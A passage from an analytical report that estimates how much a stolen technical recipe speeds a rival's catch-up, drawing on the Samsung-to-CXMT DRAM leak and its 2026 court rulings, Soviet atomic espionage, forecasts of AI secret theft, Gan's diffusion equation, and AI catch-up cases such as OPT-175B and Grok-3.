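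In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, enough for the factory's full target capacity. Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe that was certain to work, and took the order as proof that the recipe was Samsung's. If that is right, a stolen recipe can give a rival the confidence to buy all its equipment at once instead of testing a small line first, which saves time that θ does not include. An AI developer with a stolen recipe could similarly commit to a full-scale training run sooner.

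The recipe still needed work after the order. DIGITIMES reports that later development teams at CXMT validated and tested the technology, and prosecutors say the company repeatedly modified it to suit its facilities. An AI rival with the leader's code but different chips would be in a similar position.

#### The 2026 rulings

In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison, finding that he knew Samsung's technology had leaked and used it anyway. Jeon denied the charges throughout the trial but admitted them on appeal. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the appeal court cut the sentence to five years in October. Jeon's testimony deserves some caution, because a defendant who hopes for a shorter sentence has a reason to confirm the prosecutors' story, and because his job was to buy equipment rather than design the process.

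Another former Samsung manager, Kim, led CXMT's first development team and received a six-year sentence on appeal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent that case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. According to 채, most of the other defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their own experience and memory. The courts are therefore still considering how much of the process came from the document and how much from the people, which is what θ is meant to measure.

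#### Estimating θ from the memory-chip case

A crude calculation shows how much the answer depends on how experience is measured. Here it is measured in time, and catching up requires exact parity. CXMT had a working factory by 2019 and needed about four more years to reach the target process. If it spent all four years learning, it had lacked four of Samsung's five years of experience, so θ was about 0.2.

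But Samsung's five years built on everything it had learned from earlier generations. If the relevant experience is all 33 years of Samsung's DRAM work up to 2016, CXMT covered it in about seven years, which gives a θ of about 0.8. This estimate still counts the time spent building a factory as learning, and it attributes to the recipe whatever CXMT gained from its new staff, from SK Hynix and from better equipment on the market. The baseline's 0.35 lies between the two figures, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it.

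CXMT's results also show that a rival can be useful to its customers while being much less efficient than the leader. 권 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*, cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. HBM3E is the second-newest generation of HBM, the stacked memory used with AI chips. If both companies spend the same on each chip they start, each working chip costs CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as it costs SK Hynix.

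CXMT makes the chips anyway because export controls make them hard for Chinese companies to buy abroad. The tolerance in this case is at least 130%, compared with 10% in the baseline. CXMT is more competitive in ordinary DRAM. 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까* puts its share of world DRAM revenue at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, and reports an industry view that Korea's technical lead over China has shrunk to around three years in some areas.

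### Soviet atomic espionage

One famous stolen recipe is the design of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description in June 1945. The United States tested the bomb that July, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, 49 months later.

The Soviet Union's first reactor for making plutonium did not start up until June 1948, so about 35 of those months passed before the country could produce plutonium in quantity. In the last 14, it had to make enough plutonium, purify it and build the bomb, and learning can account for only part of that time. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it started later, with less money and little American help after 1946, and it tested its first bomb in October 1952. We can't infer much from either country's time about how quickly people learn from a document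 when the equipment is ready.

### Forecasts of theft and catch-up

Forecasters have tried to estimate related quantities for AI directly. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the security supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a race between an American and a Chinese AI developer. To define protection of algorithmic secrets, Dean takes each month's most useful information to be 10 kilobytes of plain text, and counts a developer as secure against a given class of attacker if it can stop that attacker from taking 1 kilobyte of it.

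For the period before the theft is complete, the forecast estimates that 2,000 employees at the leading American company will have access to important secrets in December 2026, and that 20 of them will be leaking those secrets. The share of leakers starts at 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the top 1,000 people on the Manhattan Project. Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but the figures given, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

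Many of these numbers are judgements, informed by polls of 27 and 10 workshop participants. The forecast assumes that China stays about six months behind until it steals a model's weights in early 2027. It does not estimate how long a thief would need to put stolen secrets to use, which is the delay considered here.

The amount of text leaked is also a poor guide to that delay. Twelve pages of dense handwriting hold perhaps a few tens of kilobytes, only a little more than Dean's 10 kilobytes a month. CXMT could complete a 615-step recipe with that much text, yet it still took years to make the chips. A rival can learn what to do from a few kilobytes and still have most of the work left.

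#### Gan's diffusion equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does estimate a catch-up time in months. The paper asks how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival overtook it. The rival improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. In simplified form,

rival's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the rival's own research, G is the capability gap between leader and rival, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the gap is wide, the rival has a lot to copy and advances quickly. As the gap closes, diffusion contributes less, until the rival advances only through its own research.

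If the leader halts with a gap of G₀ and the rival's own research speed stays constant, the rival catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the rival's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment the leader halts. A rival that was keeping pace with the leader was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind, and it always takes longer than this lag to catch up. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, u is about 3.9, and diffusion provides 80% of the rival's initial progress.

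In Gan's full model, research speeds up as chips accumulate and AI helps with the work. The table shows the model's results for a rival that starts six months behind.

| Rival's situation | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 |
| Growth in research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |
| Leader's research capacity, no diffusion | 4.4 |

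The baseline is an input rather than a prediction. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and chose a and δ to reproduce them. Those two judgements determine the share of progress that comes from diffusion, and the share changes a lot with them. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share is 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

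Catch-up time depends heavily on computing power. In the last row, a rival with the leader's computing power needs 4.4 months even if it learns nothing from the leader, about a third of the baseline rival's 12 months. If both countries pause for two years while computing power keeps growing, the baseline rival's catch-up time falls to 5.7 months, although the gap in capability has not changed.

A theft enters this equation as a sudden cut in the gap. With constant research speeds, a theft that closed half the gap would reduce the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and one that closed 35% would reduce it to about 9.5. The saving is less than proportional because diffusion would soon have closed much of that part of the gap anyway. The final stretch, which the rival covers mostly through its own research, takes as long as before.

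Gan's gap, though, is a difference in capability rather than in experience, which the learning curve uses. The equation gives the same speed to two rivals with equal chips and capability, even if one has run ten large jobs and the other none. It is useful for showing how leaks, chips and research combine, but it has no term for practice, so it can't be used to confirm or refute a particular θ or progress ratio.

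### Values the cases rule out

The table splits each case with usable dates at the point when the rival had its main equipment working. For CXMT that point is its 2019 announcement, and for the Soviet Union it is the start of the plutonium reactor.

| Case | Total, in months | Before the equipment worked | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 23 | about 16 | under 3, then 4 to publish |
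| xAI's founding to Grok-3 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Stolen bomb design to Soviet test | 49 | 35 | 14 |
| Stolen DRAM recipe to production | 76 to 87 | about 36 | 40 to 51 |

In the two AI cases, catching up took well under the baseline's 19 months once the equipment was ready. The most likely reason is that the baseline's 10% tolerance is much too strict for predicting when a rival's first comparable model will appear. Meta's run took 50 to 70% longer than it would have at 90% effective training time, yet it produced a model close to GPT-3. Raising the tolerance to 50% reduces the baseline delay to zero, which fits these cases better.

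The cases also rule out a starting experience near zero for any rival that employs people who have trained large models. Starting near zero, DeepSeek and xAI would each have needed about three years to catch up. For established followers, the starting share must average about 60% or more, counting their own runs, public knowledge and whatever they copy. θ could still be low for such a rival, but that would hardly matter, because the recipe would mostly repeat what the rival already knows.

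CXMT had a complete recipe, the engineers who knew it and a working factory, but still needed about four years, which is hard to reconcile with a θ close to 1. Money, export controls or a decision to sell simpler chips first may explain most of those years. No AI case contradicts a θ near 1, so the upper limit of 0.6 for a full code base is based on the manufacturing evidence.

The number of runs an organisation has completed fits the observed catch-up times worst of all the experience measures. xAI reached the largest known scale in its third generation of models, and Meta replicated GPT-3 in a single project. Person-years of relevant work would explain both, since each company had hired or trained experienced people. The largest scale reached fits well for AI but less well for CXMT's HBM3E memory, where yields remain low although the company already makes ordinary DRAM in huge volumes.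 However, HBM3E is a new product for CXMT, so its DRAM volume may not be the right scale to compare.

The observed catch-up times don't isolate learning, partly because rivals learn while they wait. Meta's engineers trained smaller models before OPT-175B, and CXMT's developed their process while the factory was being built, so the periods before and after the equipment worked each include some learning and some waiting. Rivals also choose when to start, and they tend to start after better chips and public software have made the job easier. The sample is also biased towards successes, because companies announce the models that work, and a rival that stole a recipe and failed to use it would have good reason to keep quiet.

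People also usually move with the documents, as they did at CXMT. Separating the effects of the two would require comparing rivals with similar staff and equipment, only some of which had the recipe. The closest case is CXMT's own engineers, who tried to write the process from memory and then finished it after the notes arrived. But that comparison shows only how much the notes improved a written plan, because nobody ran the factory on the first version to produce a yield that could be compared with the second.
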